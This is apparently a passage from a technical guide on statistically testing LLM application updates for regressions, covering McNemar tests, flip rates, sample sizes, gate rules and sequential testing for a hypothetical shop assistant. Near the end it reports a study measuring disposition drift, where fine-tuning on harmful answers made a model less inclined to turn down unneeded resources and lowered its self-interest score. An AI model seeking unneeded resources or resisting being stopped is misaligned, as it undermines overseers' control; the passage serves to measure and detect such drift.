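*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this version, the exact one-sided McNemar test, for detecting regressions. The test is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation, and one-sided because it counts only splits in the bad direction. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided splits in the candidate's favour, would give a p-value of 0.08 here. Because the choice of test affects the p-value, the team should make it before seeing the results.

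A p-value of 0.04 means that two equally good versions would produce a split at least this bad in 4% of comparisons, not that the candidate is 96% likely to be worse. A confidence interval is more informative about the size of the loss. The paired standard error is √(0.10 − 0.03²)/√400 ≈ 0.016, where 0.10 is the share of cases that flipped. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the loss could be negligible or twice what the team measured. A large p-value would not have been enough to rule out a meaningful regression. For that, the team would need to test whether any loss is smaller than a set margin.

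McNemar's test needs one pass or fail result for each case under each version. If the team has run five trials of each case, it can average each version's results for that case and compare the averages with a permutation test. This test randomly flips the sign of each case's difference between versions, thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as bad as the observed one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for both tests.

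Running 400 cases five times each doesn't give the team 2,000 independent cases, because trials of the same case have similar results. Cases that share a source can also fail together. If the shop wrote eight cases from one paragraph of its refund policy, a single misreading can make all eight fail. Miller found that on DROP, an eval with many questions about each passage of text, the true standard error was three times the estimate that treated the questions as independent.

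### How small a loss can the test find?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the paired test on changes to how a model runs. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and six benchmarks with 25,282 examples in total. They first made four changes that should not make the model worse: running the same command again, switching to different serving software, using one chip instead of eight, and moving to an older type of chip. Even at temperature zero, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped. The overall score moved by at most 0.14 points, and the test flagged none of the changes as a regression.

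Then they tested 13 compressed models. Most were quantized, which means that they store or process the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. For the larger 70B model, they left out one benchmark because of a fault in reading the answers, so 20,282 examples remained. Some of the results were:

| Model and change | Results that flipped | Loss in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
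| 8B, older chips | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point numbers | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit integers | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

Kübler and colleagues conclude that their method can detect losses of about 0.3 points. The evidence for losses of 0.6 points or more is very strong. The 0.29-point result is weaker, because with 13 compressed models to test, a p-value of 0.025 could easily turn up once by chance. They ran three versions of the test, which differ in how they combine the benchmarks, and flagged a model if any version gave a p-value below 5%. This raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, to at most 15%. The p-values in the table come from the version that pools all the examples.

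Most product teams have fewer than 20,000 cases, so they can't expect to detect losses this small. The experiment still shows that a loss well under one point can be real, and that flips occur even when nothing has got worse.

### Do flips show that something is wrong?

Kübler and colleagues were partly answering Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, who argued for counting flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama 2 and Yi models with six quantization methods and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, which they considered negligible, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. They argued that a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so it should be judged by how closely it matches the original, and that the flip rate is an easy measure of that.

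They also explained why gains and losses nearly cancel. Compression adds a little noise to the probabilities of the possible answers, which changes an answer mainly when the top two are close. The top two tend to be closer when the model is wrong than when it is right. With 4-bit quantization, one 70B model changed 5.0% of its right answers on a multiple-choice test and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but enough did to offset most of the losses.

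Kübler and colleagues object that the 2-point threshold is arbitrary, since a loss well below it can be statistically significant. They also point out that flips occur without compression. Their results show that a flip count is a poor way to detect regressions. Dutta and colleagues had described flip rates of 5% or more as significant. If 5% were used as a cutoff, it would flag the 8B model with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which flipped 8.7% of results and lost nothing, but miss the 70B model with 8-bit integers, which flipped 4.2% and lost 0.61 points.

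A formula from Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, makes the distinction precise. If *v* is the number of flips, *f* is the share of them that are positive and *N* is the number of cases, then

candidate's score = baseline's score + (*v*/*N*)(2*f* − 1)

For the shop, *v*/*N* is 40/400 and *f* is 14/40, so the score changes by 0.10 × (0.70 − 1) = −0.03. If 20 of the 40 flips had been positive, the score would not have changed.

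Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a compressed model's distance from the original shows which version is best. They measured how far the next-token probabilities of 28 versions of one model had moved from the original's. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, this distance correlated strongly with the number of flips (0.94) but not at all with the average benchmark score (0.00). They chose the cutoff for this group as the distance below which the correlation with the score was no longer significant. That choice partly explains the missing correlation with the score, but not the strong correlation with flips. Across all 28 versions, larger distances did go with lower scores (−0.72), because the most heavily compressed models were both very different from the original and much worse.

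A large number of flips is therefore a reason to look more closely. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" that may or may not lead to visible damage, but they have some evidence of damage that accuracy scores missed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, GPT-4 gave the original 70B model 7.43 out of 10 and its compressed versions between 6.80 and 7.23. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included one from 1954. GPT-4's grades were noisy, and some of the smaller compressed models beat their originals. Still, accuracy scores can miss damage, because no statistical test can detect a loss in something the graders don't measure. For example, if the shop's graders check only the refund amount, McNemar's test won't detect that the replies have become rude.

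### Running the baseline against itself

The most direct way to measure a suite's noise is to run the unchanged baseline twice and compare the runs as if the second were a candidate. In Liu and Han's harness experiment, rerunning an unchanged setup typically flipped as many results as changing the harness did.

Suppose the shop's rerun produces 24 flips in 400 cases, 13 negative and 11 positive. An unchanged application should produce a near-even split like this. A split of 20 to 4 would have meant that something had changed between the runs, such as the provider's model or the test database, and the team would have had to find it before testing any candidate. The candidate produced 40 flips, so it seems to have changed the assistant's behaviour on more cases than chance would. But the evidence of harm is still the split between 26 negative and 14 positive flips.

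The rerun also shows whether repeated trials would be worthwhile. A case with pass probability *p* flips between two trials with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the flip rate, here 0.03, estimates σ_A². If the candidate is about as noisy, prediction noise contributes 0.06 to the paired variance of 0.099, leaving about 0.039 for data noise. Five trials per case would cut the 0.06 to 0.012 and the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.1. Even unlimited trials would only reduce the standard error to about 1.0, so going much beyond five would help little.

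Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's output repeatable, though *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that assume it does. Thinking Machines showed that other customers' traffic can still change the output through rounding errors. The output can also change when the server processes requests one at a time, the case that *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines. Servers often save their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it for later requests, which changes how many tokens they process at once and can alter the rounding. The shop's long system prompt is identical in every request, so it is the kind of text for which servers reuse earlier work.

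*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of chips can also change a model's responses, especially if the model reasons before answering. A rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9 points from that study between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

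Teams that run their own model can make its output repeatable, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for one open-source server. The method in *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each calculation instead of rewriting all the routines, and processes 15% to 324% more text than the earlier method in the same time.

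Even when the same prompt always produces the same output, any edit to the prompt changes the model's calculation and may change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. Harmless edits can therefore still switch a test case between pass and fail.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the data noise is 1/12 and the prediction noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. This removes the prediction noise but raises the data noise to 1/4, so the total is the same, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. Wang also found about the same total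 noise at both temperatures on CRUXEval. A team that lowered the temperature only for its evals would also be testing an application that its customers don't use.

### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases a team needs depends on the smallest loss it wants to catch and on how many results flip. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula in a form suited to evals:

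*N*\* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × *s*² / δ²

Here δ is the drop to be detected and *s*² is the variance of the case-by-case differences, which for one trial per case is the share of flips minus δ². The two *z* values set the error rates. For a one-sided test at 5% with an 80% chance of catching the drop, they are 1.64 and 0.84. Kotawala uses a two-sided test, which replaces 1.64 with 1.96 and needs about a quarter more cases. The one-sided requirements are roughly:

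| True drop | 5% of results flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 190 cases | 380 | 770 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,540 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,360 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many cases. A noisier application needs more cases to detect the same drop, because the surplus of negative flips is harder to distinguish from the other flips. These figures use a normal approximation, and the exact McNemar test needs slightly more cases.

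With 400 cases and 10% of results flipping, the shop can reliably detect a drop of about 4 points. If the true drop is 3 points, the test would detect it only a little over half the time, so the team was somewhat lucky to get a p-value of 0.04. When a suite is this small for the effect, significant results also tend to overstate the drop, because only the larger measured drops reach significance.

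Kotawala's resolution ratio is the number of cases in a comparison divided by the number it needs. A ratio below 1 means the eval is too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. On a public leaderboard of open models, 11 of 40 comparisons fell below 1, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. One comparison had a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. An approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, so the gap was significant at the 0.05 level only under the approximate version. The resolution ratio was about one half, which is a clearer measure of how weak the evidence was.

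Many more cases can be needed when the cases are related. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, 432 questions would have been enough if they had been independent. But most of the gap between the two models came from particular subjects, and after correcting for this, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 were needed. Sample-size calculators can also give the wrong number, because many assume unpaired data. In Kotawala's example, applying a common shortcut to the output of three popular tools gives 515 cases, when the correct answer is 1,028.

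Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 cases is compatible with these figures only because it assumes large effects. Even if no cases improve, at least five must break for the paired test to reach significance at the 5% level (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, while 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). With 50 cases, the test can therefore detect only a change that breaks at least a tenth of the suite.

If a case flips from pass to fail, the team can run it ten more times on each version to check whether the change broke it. Suppose the baseline passes all ten and the candidate fails all ten. If the versions were equally likely to pass, the chance of all ten passes falling on the baseline would be 1 in 184,756. The team would know that the change broke this case, but little about how it affected the rest of its customers' requests.

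### False alarms from looking in many places

Teams seldom run just one test. A shop might divide its eval suite into ten slices, such as refunds, exchanges and delivery questions, and test each for a drop at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that looks through the slices afterwards and reports only the worst one will therefore often report a regression when the application hasn't changed.

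The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten slices each needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is slightly more lenient and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep the expected share of alarms that are false below 5%. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i* × 0.005, and raises an alarm for that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

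Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.2. Holm's method flags only the first, because 0.006 is larger than 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first two, because 0.006 is below 0.010. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a team that uses alarms only to decide which transcripts to read, since such a team can accept a few false alarms. Holm's method is safer if every alarm stops a release.

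These corrections make real regressions harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for ten slices, each slice needs almost twice as many cases for the same chance of detecting a drop, yet each has only a tenth of the suite. The team can use a smaller correction by choosing in advance the two or three slices that matter most and testing only those. It can also treat an apparent drop in a slice as tentative and check it with new trials.

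In the kettle case from earlier, the baseline passed 19 of 20 trials and the candidate passed 12. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two separate sets of trials, gives a p-value of about 0.01. That is good evidence of a regression if the team picked this case in advance. If the team noticed the case because it had the worst result of 50, the evidence is too weak, because the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001. Running 20 new trials on each version would then be a fair test, since it would exclude the old results that drew attention to the case.

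Requiring a perfect run causes false alarms too. Suppose a team has 50 cases that each pass 99% of the time and stops a release if any case fails. All 50 pass in only 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), so 39% of harmless changes would be blocked. With 400 such cases, fewer than 2% of runs would be perfect. For 95% of harmless changes to get through, each of the 50 cases would have to pass about 99.9% of the time.

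Engineers who face this many false alarms are likely to rerun the suite until it passes, and then the rule no longer protects against regressions. A better rule is to run each case three times and raise an alarm only if the same case fails at least twice. For the 50 cases, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 39% to about 1.5%. But it often misses partial losses. If one case's pass rate falls from 99% to 80%, the rule catches the drop only about 10% of the time. Comparing average pass rates over many trials is a better way to find such losses.

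### When every trial has to succeed

An average pass rate can stay the same while the application becomes less dependable. Suppose the baseline always passes nine cases out of ten and always fails the tenth, while the candidate passes each case 90% of the time. Both have an average pass rate of 90%, and McNemar's test would not detect the change, because the expected numbers of positive and negative flips are equal. But the candidate can fail on any request, so customers can no longer rely on the assistant for the nine kinds of request that the baseline always handled correctly.

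Suppose two versions both have an average pass rate of 90%, but the baseline always passes 90% of the cases and always fails the rest, while the candidate passes each case 90% of the time. A team can detect this difference with Yao and colleagues' pass^k, the chance that *k* trials of the same case all succeed. For *k* = 5, the baseline scores 90% and the candidate 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The team has to calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results, because raising the average pass rate to the fifth power would give 59% for both versions.

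Anthropic contrasts pass^k with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. In the earlier example of three trials with a 75% chance of success each, pass@k is about 98%, compared with about 42% for pass^k. Pass@k suits a tool that can try several solutions and keep one that works, such as a coding agent with a reliable set of tests, but not a support assistant that has to issue the correct refund the first time.

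Pass^k also makes small losses look larger. If each case's pass rate falls from 99% to 95%, pass^k for *k* = 8 falls from 92% to 66%. The larger gap may help convince a manager that the loss matters, but it isn't stronger evidence that the loss is real, because both figures come from the same trials and the noise grows with the gap. With exactly eight trials per case, a single failure takes that case's estimate from 1 to 0. The team should therefore run more than *k* trials per case, estimate pass^k for each case on both versions, and apply the permutation test to the differences.

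## Should a change ship if it improves the average but breaks cases that worked?

Suppose the shop's team tries a new model in the support assistant and runs its 400 cases. Of these, 36 that used to fail now pass and 18 that used to pass now fail, so the pass rate rises from 86% to 90.5%. One answer is to ship the new model, because more customers will get what they asked for. The other is to count each lost case more heavily than a fixed one, because people and software have come to rely on what worked.

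The disagreement is over how many fixed cases make up for one broken case. Call that number *w*. A change that fixes *F* cases and breaks *R* is worth shipping when *F* > *wR*. Someone who accepts any net gain sets *w* at 1. The shop's new model fixes 36 cases and breaks 18, so it is worth shipping if *w* is below 2.

### The case for each answer

The best argument for accepting a net gain is that the old failures hurt people too. A customer whose refund goes wrong is harmed whether or not the assistant has always mishandled that kind of refund. Rejecting every change that breaks a case that worked would also stop nearly every improvement, because the only sure way to avoid such breaks is to keep the old model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of images,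 yet their results differed on 10.4% of them.

The argument for giving new errors extra weight is that people learn where a system fails and check it there, so they tend to miss errors in cases that used to work. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are on elderly patients, so the doctor may now make worse decisions about them. Software that reads a model's output is even less able to adapt, which Yan and colleagues give as a reason why companies seldom update their classifiers.

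A net gain is a reasonable standard when users come once or twice, errors are about equally serious, and people can see a failure and recover from it. It makes sense to give broken cases extra weight when the same people use the system every day, when other programs act on its output, or when nobody checks the cases that used to work. Both situations exist at the shop, where most customers make contact too rarely to learn how the assistant usually behaves, but staff may have stopped checking small refunds because those were always right.

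### Research on backward-compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with a game. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer alone for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Workers made money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

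Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI system, from 80% to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. The result shows that a more accurate system can leave its users worse off, but it doesn't show that this usually happens, because the game deliberately penalized errors heavily.

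Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. When predicting deaths in hospital, one type of classifier improved overall but kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility. The first gains reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more.

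Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate, the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases. Some later papers divide by the number of cases the old version passed, which makes the rate equal to one minus the compatibility score. The shop's baseline passed 344 of 400 cases, and 18 of those failed after the change, so the rate is 18/400 = 4.5% by the first definition and 18/344 = 5.2% by the second.

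To lower the rate, Yan and colleagues used focal distillation. It trains the new model on the right answers and also pulls its outputs towards the old model's, with six times as much weight on examples the old model got right. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*, a project at Apple. They studied adapters, small sets of added weights that fit a general model to one task. After an update to the general model, they trained a new adapter in the usual way, then trained it further, pulling it towards the old model where it predicted the wrong token and towards the new model elsewhere.

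| Update and test | Ordinary training: accuracy, negative flips | Compatible training: accuracy, negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18, images | 69.7%, 6.4% | 69.5%, 2.4% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50, images | 74.2%, 4.9% | 73.7%, 2.9% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2, sentence completion | 72.9%, 10.3% | 79.5%, 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2, sentence completion | 78.0%, 3.1% | 77.9%, 3.3% |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5, school mathematics | 30.0%, 2.0% | 27.0%, 2.0% |

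In the second row, ordinary training fixed 9.3% of the images and broke 4.9%, while focal distillation fixed 6.8% and broke 2.9%. Focal distillation gave up about 2.5 points of fixes to avoid 2 points of losses, which is a good trade only if *w* is above about 1.2.

With Llama, accuracy rose and negative flips fell by 40%, which is *MUSCLE*'s headline figure. A more accurate model has fewer negative flips anyway, so Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by what it would be if the two models made their errors independently. By that measure, the Llama rate falls from 52% to 41%, so roughly half of the improvement comes from the higher accuracy. *MUSCLE* did little for the Phi models in the table. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the mathematics problems, and imitating it made its successor worse.

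Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. An ordinary pass-or-fail suite can't detect these changes.

Two later papers propose ways to reduce negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects the margin by which old categories win when a classifier gains new ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets an already trained model decline unanswerable questions, and uses held-out data to set a threshold for declining that keeps the loss of correct answers within a limit.

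### Keeping part of the old version

A team that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can sometimes keep the old component for part of the work. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measures what happens when neural search replaces BM25, a standard keyword search. It counts a search as successful if at least one relevant passage is in the top ten results. On 648 financial questions, a neural model called BGE fixed 184 searches and broke 28, or 9.2% of those that had worked. Small changes to BM25's settings broke only 2 to 4. The replacement is worthwhile unless *w*, the weight of a broken search relative to a fixed one, is above 6.6.

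The share of successful searches that broke depended heavily on the definition of success. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, BGE broke 2.2% of the successful searches. When Irankhah and Arif counted a search as successful only if every relevant passage was present, BGE broke 13.7%.

They also merged the old and new rankings, keeping the number of passages the same. On questions answerable from Wikipedia, one way of merging cut BGE's broken searches from 97 to 23 but lost 378 of its 1,274 fixes, or about five fixes for each broken search avoided. On HotpotQA, taking passages alternately from the two rankings reduced the number of broken searches and increased the net gain for all three neural models.

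Another option is to send risky requests to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of negative flips in six updates of open models. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how far the two models' token probabilities differed helped more often. No sign was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Most also require internal values that commercial providers don't expose. The shop could use a cruder rule and send one kind of request to the old model, but only until the provider retires it.

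### Comparing gate rules

A gate is a rule that blocks a change unless its eval results meet set conditions. The shop's results for the new model, divided into slices, are:

| Slice | Cases | Baseline passes | Candidate passes | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 160 | 144 | 152 | 12 | 4 |
| Exchanges | 100 | 82 | 92 | 13 | 3 |
| Delivery questions | 100 | 84 | 90 | 9 | 3 |
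| Orders paid partly by gift card | 40 | 34 | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 400 | 344 | 362 | 36 | 18 |

The team also has 12 cases that must always pass, such as refusing to refund somebody else's order, and runs each five times. Whether the new model may ship depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate at least as high as before | 86% → 90.5% | Pass |
| No slice falls by more than 5 points | Gift cards: 85% → 70% | **Fail** |
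| No slice is significantly worse | Gift cards: p ≈ 0.055 | Pass |
| Negative flips at most 5% of all cases | 4.5% | Pass |
| Negative flips at most 5% of earlier passes | 5.2% | **Fail** |
| Must-pass cases pass every time | 60 of 60 trials | Pass |
| Average cost at most 5 cents per conversation | 4.0 → 4.3 cents | Pass |
| 95% of replies arrive within 10 seconds | Within 8 s → within 11 s | **Fail** |

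An overall threshold is the easiest rule to apply and the least affected by chance, but it lets gains on exchanges offset losses on gift cards. A slice rule prevents that, but if it forbids any drop, it will block almost every change. Even if nothing has really changed and 10% of results flip by chance, at least one of these four slices will score lower about nine times in ten. Ma and colleagues therefore advise setting a threshold for each slice. Even a drop of 15 points on 40 cases is not conclusive, so the gift-card cases need fresh trials.

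Must-pass cases are for errors that no average gain can offset. The list should be short and the cases very reliable, since each flaky one adds false alarms. The gate also needs limits on cost and delay, because a candidate can often raise its pass rate by using more tokens or more reasoning time, and a gate based only on quality would approve every such increase.

These rules work best together. The shop could require an overall gain and a pass on every must-pass case, and limit how much any slice can get worse and how long a reply can take. The new model would fail because of gift cards and slow replies, but the team would know what to fix. The team might keep gift-card orders on the old model and shorten the new model's reasoning, then test that combination as a new candidate.

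### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

Many teams use a looser gate, which lets a change ship if a test finds no statistically significant regression. This rewards weak testing, because with 20 cases hardly any regression is significant and nearly every change passes.

Suppose the shop tests a different change on its 400 cases and gets 12 negative flips and 12 positive ones. The net change is zero, and the exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.58. To see how large a loss the result still allows, the team needs the standard error. Kübler and colleagues show that if two versions are equally good, the variance of the measured difference is the flip rate divided by the number of cases. Here that gives

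SE = √(0.06/400) ≈ 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points

The one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 × 1.22 ≈ 2.0 points, so the result is compatible with a real loss of about 2 points. For a shop with 50,000 conversations a month, that would mean 1,000 more failures each month.

In a non-inferiority test, the team chooses a margin before the run, which is the largest loss it would accept. The test assumes that the true loss is at least that large, and the change passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, this means the upper bound on the loss must be below the margin. The upper bound for the shop's change is 2.01 points, so the change passes with a margin of 3 points but narrowly fails with a margin of 2.

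An equivalence test also rules out a large gain. It consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and the change passes if the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides. (The interval is 90% because each test has a 5% error rate.) The shop's interval runs from −2.0 to +2.0 points, so the two versions are equivalent within 3 points. A non-inferiority test suits most releases, because an improvement is welcome, but an equivalence test is better for a change that should have no effect, such as moving the same model to another host.

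A smaller margin requires more test cases. If the two versions are equally good and 6% of results flip, the shop needs about 930 cases for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 3,700 with a margin of 1 point. With 400 cases and a margin of 2 points, an equally good candidate would pass less than half the time. A team that can't add more cases has to accept a wider margin or more false alarms.

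Small losses can also add up. Ten releases that each lose 1 point would all be acceptable under a 2-point margin, but together they would lower the score by 10 points. The team can guard against this by occasionally comparing the candidate with a much older version as well as the current one.

### A preset margin and a test of disposition

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) applied an equivalence test to methods that make models faster or cheaper to run. Another model rated answers to 220 prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Before the run, Kaplan chose 0.3 rating points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

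In one method, a smaller or compressed model drafts several tokens and the full model then checks them. With a lenient check, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings fell by 0.02 overall, well within the margin, but by 0.31 on Chinese prose (95% interval: −0.58 to −0.04). This change would pass a gate on the overall average but fail one on the Chinese prose slice. However, Kaplan tested so many combinations of method and subject that the drop on Chinese prose could be chance.

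With a strict check, the method should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so Kaplan used this setting to look for faults in the experiment. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This is significantly worse but also equivalent within 0.3 points, which is consistent because a difference can exist and still be too small to matter.

In October 2026, Kaplan adapted the approach to a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting being stopped and turning down resources it doesn't need. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests refusal with 35 harmful requests and the other two tendencies with 30 questions, each worded six ways. Another model classifies the replies.

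The first step is to run each unchanged version twice as a null test. Across 40 versions, the two runs' self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance.

The second step is to run positive controls, which are changes the test should detect. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. When all were harmful, the model turned down unneeded resources in 84.5% of replies, compared with 96.6% after training only on correct answers. The test could reliably detect drops of about 3 points in this setting. It was less sensitive in others, and drops on harmful requests had to be 11 to 23 points to be reliably detected.

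When the test finds no drift, the last step is to report how much drift there could still be. When three-quarters of the training data was harmful, the model's self-interest score was within 3 points of the model trained on correct answers. Unlike in the earlier study, Kaplan did not set the equivalence margins before measuring. The bounds are still informative, but a team that uses them to decide whether a change ships has to choose its margin before measuring, because otherwise it can always pick one wide enough for the change to pass.

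That reassuring result also held only with the model's reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the model trained on correct answers. An equivalence result therefore covers only the settings tested, and developers sometimes change reasoning settings, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

The study also supports slice rules. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of disposition, the overall score changed by no more than the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. In later tests with new questions, it fell by 12 points.

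### Should the prompt be retuned before a model switch?

When a team compares models using a prompt it has refined for months on one of them, that model has an advantage. The team can run the comparison in three ways, and each measures something different.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Old model and new model, both with the old prompt | The effect of replacing the model and nothing else |
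| Old model with the old prompt, new model with a retuned prompt | The effect of the release that customers would get |
| Both models, each with a newly tuned prompt | Which model is better for this application after equal effort |

Testing the new model with the existing prompt is right for an unplanned switch, such as when a provider moves an alias. It also takes little work and shows what needs retuning, but it can make a good model look bad. In Ma and colleagues' study of toxic comments, a bare instruction lost accuracy in 75% of the model updates, while a prompt with two worked examples lost accuracy in 45%. A team using the bare instruction might have rejected updates that would have worked with the other prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping old versions of prompts, since a prompt the team dropped while using an earlier model may suit the next one.

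The release gate should use the second comparison, because it tests what will ship. It doesn't show that the new model is better, since the old one might have improved as much with the same work on its prompt. A team that wants to know whether the new model justifies a higher price needs the third comparison.

If a developer retunes a prompt on the same cases the gate uses, the gate's result will be too favourable. Suppose the developer tries ten equally good prompts, and chance moves each one's score by about 1 point. The highest-scoring prompt will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The developer should tune on one set of cases and run the gate on another.

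Even careful retuning may not bring back the cases that used to work. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a fresh adapter for each new model, a more thorough adjustment than rewriting a prompt. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 still broke about 10% of the sentence-completion cases, while the average hardly changed. A retuned candidate therefore needs to be compared with the old version case by case, like any other change.

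## How can frequent changes be tested at an affordable cost?

Reliable comparisons take many trials, and every trial of an agent costs money. *AgentAssay* gives the example of a suite of 50 scenarios, each run 100 times to detect a 10-point drop in that scenario, for a total of 5,000 runs. A complex agent on a leading model might cost $5 to $15 a run, so one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

If anything, 100 trials is too few. The paper's formula for comparing two versions gives about 215 trials of each to catch a fall from 90% to 80% nine times out of ten. But the bill is so high partly because each scenario in the illustration gets a separate verdict, and partly because the agent is expensive. The shop's assistant costs 4 cents a conversation. Running its 400 cases five times on both versions takes 4,000 conversations and costs $160, before the judge's fees. That is cheap for a release,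 but testing ten edits a day this way would cost $1,600 a day.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Suppose a case about split refunds used to pass 90% of the time, and the team wants to know whether the candidate's pass rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, a test with the number of trials fixed in advance needs about 100 trials.

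The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score instead. After each trial, the tester adds the logarithm of how much likelier that result would be at 80% than at 90%:

- for a pass, ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ −0.12
- for a failure, ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ +0.69

The candidate passes when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25 and fails when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89. Testing continues while the score is between these limits. Each failure cancels about six passes. From the start, twenty passes in a row are enough to pass the candidate, and five failures in a row are enough to fail it.

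If the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes 55 to 60 trials on average, a little over half the fixed number. If the true rate is about 85%, the results don't clearly favor either rate, and the average rises to between 80 and 90. Some runs take much longer, so a team needs to cap the number of trials.

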